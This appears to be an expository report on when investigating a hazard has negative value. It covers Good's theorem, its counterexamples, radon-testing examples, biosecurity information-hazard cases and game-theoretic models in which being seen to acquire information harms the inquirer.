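# When Investigating a Hazard Makes It Worse: The Negative Value of Observable and Shared Inquiry

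## What the value of information is and how others come to share it

The value of information, a measure common in decision theory, statistics and economics, is how much a decision maker gains by learning something before choosing. A homeowner might test the air before paying for a ventilation system, and a health agency might study a virus before ordering vaccine, each hoping to make a better choice. People usually forgo such inquiry because it takes money and time. Could it be wise to leave a danger uninvestigated even when investigating it takes no money or time?

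The standard view is that investigating a natural hazard does not make a person facing it alone worse off. The question is harder when other people are involved. Some hazards, such as an engineered virus or an attack on a bank's software, exist only if somebody creates them, and the people who might do so can sometimes watch the inquiry or read its findings.

### One decision maker and a natural hazard

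Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, represents a person's beliefs as numbers between 0 and 1 that obey the laws of probability, and her preferences as utilities, which measure how much she values each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of its utilities in all possible states of the world, each weighted by the probability of that state. Her prior is the set of probabilities she has before some evidence arrives, and her posterior is the set she has afterwards. She calculates the posterior probability of a hypothesis by dividing the prior probability that the hypothesis and the evidence are both true by the prior probability of the evidence. The value of information is the expected utility of deciding after learning something, minus the expected utility of deciding without it.

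Radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, is a convenient example because it seeps into houses from the ground without anyone putting it there. Price and Gelman (2004), in *Should you measure the radon concentration in your home?*, worked out when an American homeowner should test for it. They assumed that a system that lowers radon for thirty years costs about $2,000, and they valued a life at $200,000, a low figure that they inferred from the government's threshold for action. At 4 picocuries per litre of air, they expected 0.02 radon deaths in an average household over those thirty years, and they assumed that the risk rises in proportion to the level.

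For simplicity, suppose that a house has either a high level of 12 picocuries or a low level of 1, and that the owner's prior probability of the high level is 10%. At the high level, her household can expect 0.06 deaths, a loss of $12,000. The system would reduce the level to 2 picocuries and the expected loss from cancer to $2,000, but she would also have to pay for the system. At the low level, the expected loss is $1,000, and the system would not reduce it.

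| | High radon (10%) | Low radon (90%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $12,000 | $1,000 | $2,100 |
| Install the system | $4,000 | $3,000 | $3,100 |

Without a test she should do nothing and accept an expected loss of $2,100. Suppose she can take a free test (the real one costs about $50) that reads positive in 90% of high-radon houses and 10% of low-radon ones. The probability of a positive reading is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Half of that comes from high-radon houses, so a positive reading raises her probability of high radon from 10% to 50%. She should then install the system, at an expected loss of $3,500 against $6,500 for doing nothing. A negative reading lowers the probability to about 1.2%, and she should do nothing, at an expected loss of about $1,134. Her expected loss with the test is therefore 0.18 × $3,500 + 0.82 × $1,134, or $1,560, which makes the test worth $2,100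 − $1,560 = $540. A perfect test would be worth $800.

The $540 is an average. In nine houses out of a hundred, the test raises a false alarm and the owner wastes $2,000. In another nine, it catches a real problem and saves her $8,000. As Pettigrew points out, true evidence can still mislead, and learning is worthwhile because the helpful cases outweigh the misleading ones in expectation.

The general formula is short. Let *e* stand for a possible finding, *a* for an available act and EU for expected utility:

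Value of information = Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) − max EU(*a*)

The sum runs over all the possible findings, and "max" picks out the best act in each case. If the same act is best whatever the finding, the value is zero. That is roughly the position in Sacramento, California, where Price and Gelman put the chance that a long-term measurement would fall below the government's threshold at 99%, and concluded that for a house without a basement even a cheap test was not worth its price. In Lebanon County, Pennsylvania, a similar house had a 47% chance of needing the system. (The example treats dollars as if they were utility. People who weigh large losses more heavily need more care: *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a prize-winning paper in decision analysis, notes that the gain in expected utility and the most one would pay for the information can then rank sources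 differently.)

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *The Value of Information and Control*, states flatly that the value of information is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Good's theorem, named after the statistician I. J. Good, gives the conditions under which free information never has negative expected value for a decision maker of this kind. Both halves of the formula use the same prior, an assumption that is easy to miss. The owner's probability of high radon is 10% whether or not she tests, which is reasonable because a detector in the basement does not affect the gas in the soil. Philosophers call this condition act-state independence, meaning that choosing an act, including inquiring, does not change the probabilities of the states of the world.

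### What other people may learn

People, unlike radon, may respond to an inquiry, and their response depends on whether they know that it is under way, what it found, or how to act on the finding.

An *observable inquiry* is one that others can tell is taking place, whether or not they learn its result. Banerjee and Breon-Drish, in *Dynamic Information Acquisition and Strategic Trading* (2017), study a trader who can pay to find out what an asset is worth. They define observability as whether the dealer who sets prices can see that the trader has bought information. The dealer never sees the information itself, but seeing the purchase is enough to change how people behave. Hauk and Hurkens, in *Secret information acquisition in Cournot markets* (2001), analysed firms that research demand before deciding how much to produce, and found that they buy less research when their competitors cannot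 see them buying it.

*Shared findings* are results that reach others through publication, a leak or inference. People tend to forget inference. In the model from *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin 2022), someone who wants a project approved runs a test that produces evidence only some of the time. If she gets evidence, she can disclose it or pretend that she got none. The pretence is believable only because the test sometimes fails to produce evidence. If everyone knew that the test always gave a result, her silence would suggest that the result was bad. Others can therefore infer something about the findings of an observable inquiry even when the investigators publish nothing.

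Knowing about a finding does not always make someone able to use it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that a single person could exploit a flaw in a banking program, but only a large, state-like organisation could build nuclear weapons, even if others knew exactly how. Using a finding can take money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily get from print. The same finding may therefore be dangerous if a hostile government has it but harmless if a small terrorist group does.

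Lewis and colleagues describe a case that shows how much these kinds of knowledge can differ. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and other scientists worried that a similar change might let smallpox escape its vaccine. An outsider who knew only that a laboratory was working on mouse control would have learned very little. He would have learned much more from the finding, but to act on it he would still have needed smallpox virus, which no longer circulates, and the skill to alter it.

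### Starting, finishing and disclosing

Some critics of the mousepox work thought the researchers should not have published it. Another group at the same institution thought nobody should have attempted the experiment, because the result was predictable. There were also stories of other scientists who got a surprising and possibly dangerous result, threw out their virus stocks, and published nothing.

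Investigators decide separately whether to start an inquiry, finish it and disclose the result, and they know more at each decision. Before they start, they can only estimate what they might find. Partway through, they have partial results and can still stop. Once they have finished, they can withhold the finding but can no longer avoid knowing it. Economic models separate the steps in a similar way. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), a sender chooses what evidence to gather, sees what it shows, and then decides whether to pay to have it certified for the receiver, who may or may not have observed the gathering.

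Institutions have often left this question until the end of a project. In 2011 two teams had already made the H5N1 bird flu virus more transmissible and submitted papers on it when the United States government's biosecurity advisory board considered the matter and recommended against publication. Lewis and colleagues think it is better to weigh foreseeable hazards before the work begins, partly because a late attempt at secrecy draws attention to what it is meant to hide. The Meselson Center at RAND, an American policy research organisation, has since drafted a similar procedure. Under its working paper, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), which has not been peer reviewed, researchers would assess the hazard while writing the proposal, again by the project's midpoint, and once more at the end. Reviewers could let a project go ahead, restrict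 what it publishes about methods or data, or in rare cases halt it.

Whether to investigate and what to do with the result are separate decisions, but they depend on one another. Price and Gelman work backwards through the homeowner's problem, settling what she should do after each possible reading before asking whether she should test at all. The same order makes sense for a dangerous subject. Whether a team should start depends on what it will do with the result, and a team that can keep a secret faces a different choice from one that cannot. Good intentions may not be enough to keep a result secret because, as Bostrom (2011) observes in *Information Hazards*, someone who gets a good idea will be tempted to share it.

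Disclosure can also be partial. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about the risks of sharing biological information, suggest that telling one key researcher, or publishing in an obscure subfield's journal, sometimes brings almost all of the benefit while avoiding most of the risk.

### Information hazards, defenders and adversaries

Most of this literature uses the philosopher Bostrom's term *information hazard*. It means a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Because the information only has to be at risk of spreading, the term can include an unpublished result.

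Bostrom considers only true information, so he sets aside harms from false information, such as when a drug company wrongly persuades people that a carcinogenic drug is safe. This distinction can be hard to apply while research is still going on. In 2013 a group of scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence because they considered it too dangerous to release. Other laboratories later examined the organism and, according to Lewis and colleagues, contradicted the claim about the antitoxins. If those laboratories were right, the claim was never an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, though the sequence could still have been one, because it was accurate data about a real toxin.

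Calling something an information hazard does not settle whether anyone should suppress it. Bostrom lists ways knowledge can do harm but explicitly declines to say how common or serious these harms are compared with the benefits. The label also depends on whose interests are at stake. A burglar, for example, faces an information hazard when the police might learn where he is.

In this report, the *defender* investigates a hazard to prevent it or reduce its harm, and the *adversary* would create the hazard on purpose if doing so seemed worthwhile. The defender may be a health agency, a university laboratory or a software company, and may not know who the adversary is or whether there is one.

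An adversary can reduce the value of information and even make it negative, as the radon example shows. Suppose the numbers stay the same, but the high level now occurs only if an adversary causes it, and he may notice the test. If the test leaves the probability at 10%, it is still worth $540. If his noticing raises the probability to 20%, the expected loss with the test rises to $1,920, and the test is worth only $180. At 25% it is worth nothing. At 30% its value is minus $180, so the owner is better off not testing, even if the test is free. Ignoring the reading would not help her, because the testing itself caused the harm, and at 30% she would do even worse without the reading.

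How often and how strongly real adversaries respond in this way is an empirical question. Decision theorists in Good's tradition hold that free information never harms a rational decision maker, while game theorists show that it can harm her when others know she has acquired it. Writers on information hazards warn that studying a danger can help those who would create it, and advocates of open research reply that open study prevents more harm than it causes.

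## The view that free information never harms a rational decision maker

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why people who treat probability as a logical relation between a hypothesis and the evidence should bother to make new observations, since on that theory a probability based on two facts is as correct as one based on two thousand. I. J. Good took up Ayer's question in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). He answered that observations help people choose. If the observations are free or nearly free, someone who maximises expected utility can expect to gain from them, or at worst to be no worse off.

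Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who spent 1929–30 in Cambridge, published the argument before Good did, in the journal *Mind* in 1931. According to Pettigrew, her paper contains Good's central result and the definition it depends on: the practical value of a set of beliefs is the utility of whatever act it leads a person to choose. Later writers neglected the paper, as Torsell points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024). The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had worked out a version in the 1920s, but it remained unpublished until it appeared as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* in 1990.

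Leonard Savage put a form of the theorem into *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the book from which Good took his decision theory. His reason, which Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, is that "the person is free to ignore the observation". Good then put the result to a new use, showing that maximising expected utility implies Rudolf Carnap's rule that people should take account of all the evidence they have.

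### The proof

The homeowner's radon test shows how the proof works. Her expected losses can be grouped by the reading she might get instead of by the true radon level in the house.

| | Positive reading (18%) | Negative reading (82%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $6,500 | $1,134 | $2,100 |
| Install the system | $3,500 | $3,012 | $3,100 |
| Best act after each reading | $3,500 | $1,134 | $1,560 |

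Without the test she has to choose a single row, and the better one costs her $2,100. With the test she can take the lower figure from each column. She then pays no more in any column than she would have in the better row, so her average cost can't be higher.

The general proof has the same structure but uses utilities instead of losses. Let P(*s*) be the probability of a state *s* and U(*a*, *s*) the utility of the act *a* in that state.

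1. Someone who decides now picks the act with the highest expected utility, so she can expect max Σ P(*s*) U(*a*, *s*), where the sum runs over the states.
2. Her probability for each state is the average of the probabilities she would have after the various findings: P(*s*) = Σ P(*e*) P(*s* | *e*). Putting this into the expression in step 1 turns it into max Σ P(*e*) EU(*a* | *e*), which is the maximum of an average.
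3. Someone who learns the finding before she decides will pick the best act for that finding. She does not yet know which finding it will be, so she can expect Σ P(*e*) max EU(*a* | *e*), which is the average of the maxima.
4. Call the act she would choose now *a\**. For every finding *e*, the best act given *e* is at least as good as *a\** given *e*, since *a\** is one of the acts she can choose from. Multiplying by P(*e*) and adding up over all the findings gives the result: the average of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the average.

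The two are equal only when *a\** is still among the best acts after every finding that has some chance of turning up.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation, with US states corresponding to the findings. A government that wants to maximise total income could impose one tax regime on the whole country, or it could choose for each state the regime that raises the most income there. The second approach raises at least as much in every state as any uniform regime would, so it raises at least as much in total.

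The information does not have to be reliable, as long as the decision maker has an opinion about how reliable it is. In another of Ahmed and Salow's examples, somebody can bet $1 at even odds that the racehorse Red Rum will win, and can listen to a tipster first. She thinks the tipster is equally likely to back Red Rum or not, and she would put the horse's chances at 60% if he does and 30% if he does not. Her present estimate is therefore 45%, and she should not bet. If she listens, she will bet half the time, with an expected profit of 20 cents per bet, so the tip is worth 10 cents to her. A tipster who knew nothing about horses would leave her estimate at 45% whatever he said, so his tip would be worth nothing but would do her no harm.

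Ramsey drew the result as a graph, which Skyrms reproduces in *The Value of Knowledge*. The horizontal axis shows the probability of some hypothesis, and the vertical axis shows the expected utility of the best act at that probability. The curve sags in the middle because someone who is nearly certain either way can choose an act that suits the facts. New evidence will raise or lower her probability, but the expected change is zero because her prior is the average of her possible posteriors. On a sagging curve, the average height of two points is greater than the height of the curve at their average probability.

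Skyrms uses this picture to extend the theorem to evidence that nobody could state as a definite finding, such as a glimpse in bad light or an afternoon's hard thought. The extension requires only that the person trust her future change of mind, meaning that if she knew now that she would later be 80% confident of something, she would already be 80% confident of it. Ulysses lacked this trust. He expected the sirens to convince him that the rocks were safe, so he arranged beforehand not to hear them, or to be unable to act if he did.

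A version of this view also applies to people who have no decision to make. Pettigrew describes Graham Oddie's 1997 theorem that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's beliefs and very often raises it.

This is a strong case for inquiry because it holds even when the information is unreliable or unwelcome, and even when the person does not know in advance what she will do with it. Anyone who thinks a free investigation would leave the investigator worse off has to dispute at least one of Good's assumptions.

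### What Good assumed

He assumed that the observation has negligible cost. He also assumed that the decision maker has a single probability for each state, updates by conditionalization (the rule the homeowner used to work out her posterior) and then maximises expected utility. Finally, he assumed that knowing a finding does not change how much she values any outcome, and that act-state independence holds.

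The theorem assumes that information has no cost, and Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs, so the theorem is no reason to check a tax return with every accountant in town. Skyrms describes someone who can always get more free information and can always put off her decision a little longer. If she made a policy of collecting it, she would never act. Each delay might look free on its own, but over the whole series she would lose everything she hoped to gain by acting.

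The assumption about updating is demanding because the decision maker has to be sure in advance that she will update correctly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He also imagines a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then chooses the worst act available. Both would do better not to see the evidence. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that even ordinary people often have good reason to doubt that they will update correctly, and that rationality can then require them to turn down free and relevant information. Wheeler shows that the theorem can also fail for people whose probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers.

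Ahmed and Salow dispute the theorem on two other points. One is its requirement that people maximise expected utility. Suppose a lottery draws a whole number from 1 to 100. Given a choice between $5 million if the number is from 2 to 11 and $1 million if it is from 1 to 11, most people choose the $5 million. If both options also pay $1 million when the number is 12 or higher, the second option pays $1 million for certain, and most people switch to it. The economist Maurice Allais made these preferences famous. No one who maximises expected utility can have them, because adding the same prize to both options should not change which is better.

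Suppose that someone with these preferences can find out, before choosing, whether the number is higher than 11. If it is, her choice makes no difference in either version of the lottery. If it is not, both versions leave her the same choice, between $1 million for certain and ten chances in eleven of $5 million, so she can no longer choose differently in the two versions. In at least one version, the information may lead her to take what she now rejects and can never help her get what she now wants, so she would rather not know. A defender of Good can answer that her preferences were already irrational. Ahmed and Salow claim only that it is not obvious whether her preferences are rational, and several respectable theories of choice allow them.

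The view also depends on what counts as an observation. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with one hand and sixty unmarked positions. A person who glances at it can tell where the hand is to within one position on either side. If it points at 53, she learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. So whenever the hand is on an odd number, a glance makes an even number seem twice as likely as an odd one, and the reverse happens when the hand is on an even number. Before or after looking, she can buy either of two bets for 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the number is odd, and the other pays $1 if it is even. Before she looks, each has a 50% chance of paying, so neither is worth buying. After she looks, she will think one of them has a 67% chance of paying, buy it, and lose. She can work this out beforehand, so she should not look.

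She could correct for this if she knew that her evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54", because she could then infer that the hand was on 53. But she can't tell from a glance exactly what she has learned from it. Some philosophers deny that evidence can work like this, and Ahmed and Salow admit that the question is open. If Ahmed and Salow are right, Good's argument fails here because he assumed that the possible findings were mutually exclusive, as a positive and a negative reading are, whereas the things she might learn from the clock overlap.

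### Acting on an answer without learning it

Ahmed and Salow think the sound advice behind the theorem is that a rational person will make what she does depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can freely do so. This has little to do with learning the answer. She might program a computer to place her bet one way if a coin contains lead and the other way if it does not, and never find out which. Similarly, a homeowner could buy a fan that switches itself on when the radon level is high, and never see a reading. Ahmed and Salow do not conclude that people should stop gathering information before they act.

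This advice is easier to defend than Good's. Someone who can tie her act to the answer in any way she likes can also choose to do the same thing whatever the answer is. She therefore keeps every option she had before, and adding options can't make the best one worse. The argument requires her preferences to be consistent enough to rank her options, but she need not maximise expected utility, so it applies to people with Allais's preferences too. It also explains what is wrong with the clock. A person would gladly tie her bet to the real position of the hand if she could, but glancing at the clock ties her bet to that position the wrong way round.

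Savage's remark about ignoring the observation is an argument for this advice. Someone who can choose her whole plan beforehand can decide to carry on as before whatever she finds, but if she looks first and decides afterwards, she may not be able to stick to that plan, even if she would have chosen it in advance.

### When looking or knowing does the damage

The people in these examples make mistakes in what they believe or choose after looking. In other cases, the act of looking or the knowledge itself can harm even a person who is as rational as Good's argument assumes.

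Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel because she likes suspense. Before choosing, she can read a plot summary that reveals the villain, but then she would rather have the biography. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to her, the biography 6, and the novel without its suspense 3. She gets 10 if she skips the summary and 6 if she reads it.

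Good's formula leaves out this loss and puts the value of the summary at zero. She will enjoy the novel whether the butler, the gardener or the vicar did it, as long as she does not know, so the novel is the best choice whoever the villain is. Knowing who did it ruins the book. Schwarz thinks the point is general, since anyone who finds something out also comes to know that she has found it out, and Good's possible findings do not include that second fact. His repaired version of the theorem requires that an act be as likely to bring a given amount of utility when the person has found out that *e* is true as when *e* is true and she has not found out.

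Looking can also change the facts. Skyrms takes his example from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When the moment comes, Abbott asks whether he is sure the match is dry. Costello is sure, because he lit it a little while ago to check. The test was accurate and otherwise free, but it used up the match.

Cases like this break act-state independence, and theorists have connected them mainly with games, where other people respond to what a player does. Wheeler credits Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) with tracing several puzzles about decisions to failures of this independence. But it can also fail when no other agent is involved, as in a toy case of Seidenfeld's where deciding to observe lowers the probability of a state from 0.75 to 0.60.

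Suppose the person can take a bet that wins $1 if the state holds and loses $1 if it does not, and that her observation will be right 80% of the time.

| | Probability of the state | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet without observing | 0.75 | $0.50 |
| Observe, if observing changed nothing | 0.75 | $0.55 |
| Observe, as the case really stands | 0.60 | $0.40 |
| Observe, then ignore the result and bet | 0.60 | $0.20 |

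When she observes, she bets only if the result is favourable, and on average she ends up 10 cents worse off than if she had not observed. Had the probability stayed at 0.75, she would have won 60 cents and lost 5 on average, making the observation worth 5 cents, which is also the answer she would get by putting 0.75 into both halves of Good's formula. If she ignored the result, she could expect only 20 cents, so she cannot get back to where she started that way, contrary to what Savage's argument suggests. An observation that was right more than 90% of the time would still have been worth making. Free information can do harm when act-state independence fails, but whether it does depends on how much there is to learn.

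Schwarz describes a stranger case, in which looking changes nothing but still leads to a worse choice. A woman is about to take either a black box or a white one, and she may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining, which does not affect what the boxes contain. A reliable predictor has already filled them. If the predictor foresaw that she would look, the black box contains $1 and the white box is empty. If the predictor foresaw that she would not look, the white box contains $2 and the black box is empty. She thinks the two predictions equally likely. If she does not look, she will take the white box, which she now expects to contain $1 on average. If she looks, she will conclude that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box, which she now expects to contain 50 cents on average, so she prefers not to look.

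This reasoning belongs to causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about. Looking cannot affect a prediction already made, so the woman still treats both predictions as equally likely when deciding whether to look. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it would indicate, and Skyrms agrees that the theorem fails there. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if she foresaw that the chooser would take that box and leave a visible $1,000 behind. An evidential decision theorist will refuse a free look into the closed box, because whatever she saw, she would then take the $1,000 as well, and being someone who does that is a sign that the box is empty.

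Skyrms believed that the theorem held within causal decision theory, provided that the information is free and the results only inform people about the state of the world. Schwarz finds the argument hand-wavy and offers the two boxes as one reason to doubt it. Real predictors are much less reliable than the one in that case, and a hazard policy should not rest on them. But the case does show that a person may learn more from an inquiry than its finding. She also learns that she is the sort of person who inquires, and someone else may already have acted on that.

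### Whether these cases only hide a cost

Wheeler describes the usual Bayesian reply as a piece of lore. Purported exceptions to the theorem, it runs, are not exceptions at all, because in each of them the learning has a hidden cost. Once the cost is out in the open, the person faces an ordinary trade-off between choosing well and paying for it, which is the kind of problem that Bayesian methods handle best. (Wheeler himself thinks the theorem much narrower than the lore allows.)

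This is a good reply for several of the cases. The reader who looks up the villain loses the suspense. When Costello struck the match, he found out whether it was dry, but he also used it up. If he could have found out by touching it, he should have done so, and Good's advice would have been sound. Seidenfeld's observer likewise learns something but disturbs what she is observing. Separating the learning from the disturbance is useful because it leads us to ask whether we could get the same information another way, without the disturbance.

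The harm of knowing something cannot always be separated from the harm of finding it out. Knowing who the villain is spoils a novel's suspense however the reader learns it, so in that case the harm comes from the knowledge itself. A reader of Schwarz's page suggested treating the spoiled novel and the unspoiled one as different acts, which saves the theorem in a way. But the proof assumes that the same acts are available before and after the observation. If looking takes "read the novel in suspense" off the list, the person who looks can no longer do everything she could have done before, and Savage's reason for thinking that she cannot lose no longer applies.

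The reply is less convincing for the clock and Allais's lottery, where looking uses nothing up and spoils no suspense. The only drawback is that the person will then make a choice she now thinks is a mistake. If that were enough to make the information not free, "free" would mean only "not harmful on balance", and the theorem would be a tautology. For the theorem to have any content, people must be able to tell whether an observation is free before they know whether it is worth making. For these two cases, defenders do better to argue that the preferences are irrational or that evidence does not work as Ahmed and Salow suppose.

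Publicity seems to meet that criterion. In the radon case where an adversary's response raises the probability of a high level to 30%, a defender of the theorem can say that the information is still worth $540 and that being noticed costs $720, so the radon test costs more than its information is worth.

The sums are right, but the cost of being noticed depends on how well the owner can respond, whereas a test kit costs the same whatever she does afterwards. Suppose that the adversary notices the test and the laboratory then loses the sample. With a 30% chance of high radon and no reading, she should install the system, at an expected loss of $3,300. Before she was noticed, she faced a loss of $2,100, so the same action by the adversary now costs her $1,200. She therefore cannot look up the cost of being noticed and subtract it from the value of the test. To calculate that cost, she has to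 work out what the adversary will do and how she will respond, which means solving the whole problem without the theorem's help.

Ahmed and Salow's advice faces the same difficulty. A fan that switches itself on may attract less notice than a test, and if so it is the better choice. But an adversary who sees the fan being installed can respond to that too, and then the decision maker can't make her act depend on the radon level for free.

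Counting publicity as a cost saves the theorem, but a defender can then no longer use the theorem as a reason to investigate. Good himself claimed only that new evidence is worth having when its cost is negligible. For radon, a homeowner can check that by looking at the price of a test kit. A health agency considering whether to study a virus that somebody might build would have to know who is likely to notice the study and how they would respond.

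## The view that information can harm when others know it was acquired

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, which is the problem that Good's theorem leaves out. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations*, a 1976 paper, traces the difficulty to act-state independence, because an experiment on nature may also change the experimenter's competitors, who are part of her environment. Game theorists have built many examples in which a player loses by learning something for free. One of the simplest is in Martin Osborne's textbook *An Introduction to Game Theory*.

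### Osborne's two players

Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row picks Top or Bottom, and Column picks Left, Middle or Right. Their payoffs also depend on which of two equally likely states the world is in. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Top | 1, 0.50 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.75 |
| State 1, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, Top | 1, 0.50 | 1, 0.75 | 1, 0 |
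| State 2, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

(In Osborne's general version, Column's 0.50 and 0.75 are 2ε and 3ε, where ε lies between 0 and ½. The table takes ε to be ¼.)

Suppose that neither player knows the state. Middle and Right each give Column nothing half the time, so on average either one gives her 0.375 if Row picks Top and 1.5 if he picks Bottom. Left gives her 0.50 and 2, so she picks Left whatever she expects Row to do. Row can work this out, so he picks Bottom, which gives him 2 instead of 1. Bottom and Left form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would do better by changing only his or her own, and each player gets 2.

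Now suppose that Column learns the state, and Row knows that she has learned it but not what she learned. Whatever Row does, Right is better for her than Left in state 1, and Middle is better than Left in state 2, so she will not pick Left. Row can work this out without knowing the state. He sees that Bottom will now give him nothing, so he switches to Top. He gets 1 and Column gets 0.75, which leaves both worse off than before, even though the information was free.

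Savage's remedy was to ignore the observation. Column would gladly do that if Row believed she would, because they would both get 2 again. But Row knows that Column would be turning down 3 to take 2, and nothing binds her to do it. Osborne concludes, in a passage Wheeler quotes, that more information cannot make someone deciding alone worse off, but it can harm a player in a game if the others know she has it. Wheeler accepts only the second claim, because he thinks free information can also harm someone deciding alone.

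The harmful information can also be about the other player's move. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) describes two manufacturers of the same product who each decide how much to make. Suppose that production costs nothing and that the price in dollars is 12 minus their total output. If they decide at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is $4 and each earns $16. If the second firm can see the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first will make 6 units. The second firm's best response is then to make 3, so the price falls to $3 and the second firm earns $9 while the first earns $18. If the second firm ignored what it saw and still made 4 units, it would earn only $8. The first firm knows this, so it can safely make 6.

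### Learning and being known to have learned

In Osborne's comparison, Column learns the state and Row learns that Column has learned it. Considering these two changes separately gives four possible payoffs for Column.

| | Row thinks Column is uninformed | Row thinks Column is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Column is uninformed | 2 | 0.50 |
| Column is informed | 3 | 0.75 |

Learning the state raises Column's payoff by 1 if Row suspects nothing and by 0.25 if he already thinks she knows it. Row's belief that she knows it lowers her payoff by 1.5 if she is uninformed and by 2.25 if she is informed. She does worst when Row wrongly thinks she has looked, so if she cannot dispel his suspicion, she is better off looking.

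Row does not have to be certain that Column knows the state to switch to Top. If he thinks she knows it with probability *q*, Bottom gives him 2(1 − *q*) on average and Top gives him 1, so he switches only when *q* is greater than ½. An inquiry that raised *q* from 10% to 40% would therefore not harm Column, but one that raised it from 40% to 60% would harm her greatly.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that theorists had drawn their conclusion from such examples by comparing the equilibria of two different games, one in which the player has the information and one in which she does not. He argued that both situations have to be part of a single larger game. He then proved that a player whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

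In Osborne's case, the larger game might begin with a coin toss that decides whether Column learns the state. If Row does not see the result, he has to make the same choice whether or not Column is informed, and she is never worse off for being informed. If he does see it, he gains information too. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, take Neyman's point to be that a player may prefer not to receive information because the other players would know that she was receiving it.

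Neyman is right about where the harm comes from, and his result is a good reason to investigate in secret where possible. It helps less when others can observe the inquiry. Column would get 3 if she could learn in secret, but if Row can see her looking, she has to choose between 2 and 0.75. *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions*, a note in *Operations Research*, describes how a decision maker who acquires information publicly may have to revise her initial probabilities, possibly by enough to make the information's value negative. The radon example with an adversary worked this way.

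An outsider can also exploit the difference between learning and being known to have learned. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study a "maven", someone with information relevant to a game he is not playing. They ask which outcomes he could make the game's only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players. In Osborne's game, a maven would make both players worse off by openly and truthfully telling Column the state. Column should be willing to give up to 1.25 to keep him quiet.

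### Shared interests and pure conflict

Column's knowledge hurts her because her interests only partly overlap with Row's. Both would prefer Bottom and Left to the outcome they get, but once she knows the state she can gain at his expense, so he protects himself. Theorists have found that the harm disappears when the players' interests either coincide or are completely opposed.

Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, study games with shared interests, where one combination of payoffs is the best available for every player once they have the information. They prove that such a game has an equilibrium with those payoffs, and that no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. Two rescuers looking for the same lost walker would be in this position if neither cared who found him. Bassan and colleagues also show that, for any range of possible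 payoffs without a common best, one can construct a game in which some player prefers to have less information.

Their card game, retold in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021), does not meet the condition. One player guesses aloud whether a hidden card is red or black, and then the other guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player should always name the opposite colour, and each can expect $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2. The players' ignorance is worth $2 in total because it leads them to name different colours, which guarantees that one of them wins the $6.

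In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Lehrer and Rosenberg note that more information never harms a player in such a game, and Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend the result to games with infinitely many possible observations and acts. The result holds even if the opponent knows that the player has the information. In equilibrium, each player gets what she can guarantee herself against the best possible opponent. Information gives her more strategies and takes none away, so what she can guarantee does not fall. Savage's argument works here because she does not need her opponent to believe that she will ignore what she knows.

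Bertschinger and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict this, but they define "more information" differently. They show that in almost every game, including zero-sum games, some small change in what a player can observe gives her more information and leaves her worse off, unless there are limits on which changes are allowed. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel count one source as better than another only if someone could reproduce the worse source by adding noise to the better one. Bertschinger and colleagues instead measure information with a single number, usually the mutual information between a signal and what it is about, which is roughly how much the signal changes a person's probabilities on average.

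The radon example shows that a test can carry more mutual information and still be worth less. The original test detects 90% of high-radon houses, gives a false alarm in 10% of the others, and is worth $540. Suppose a new test detects 98% but gives a false alarm in 14%. It carries about 8% more mutual information because it almost never misses a high level. But the extra false alarms cost the homeowner more than the extra detections save her, so the new test is worth only $532, even though no other player is involved. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that the economists Radner and Stiglitz rejected single-number measures of information because such measures allow information to have a negative value even for someone deciding alone.

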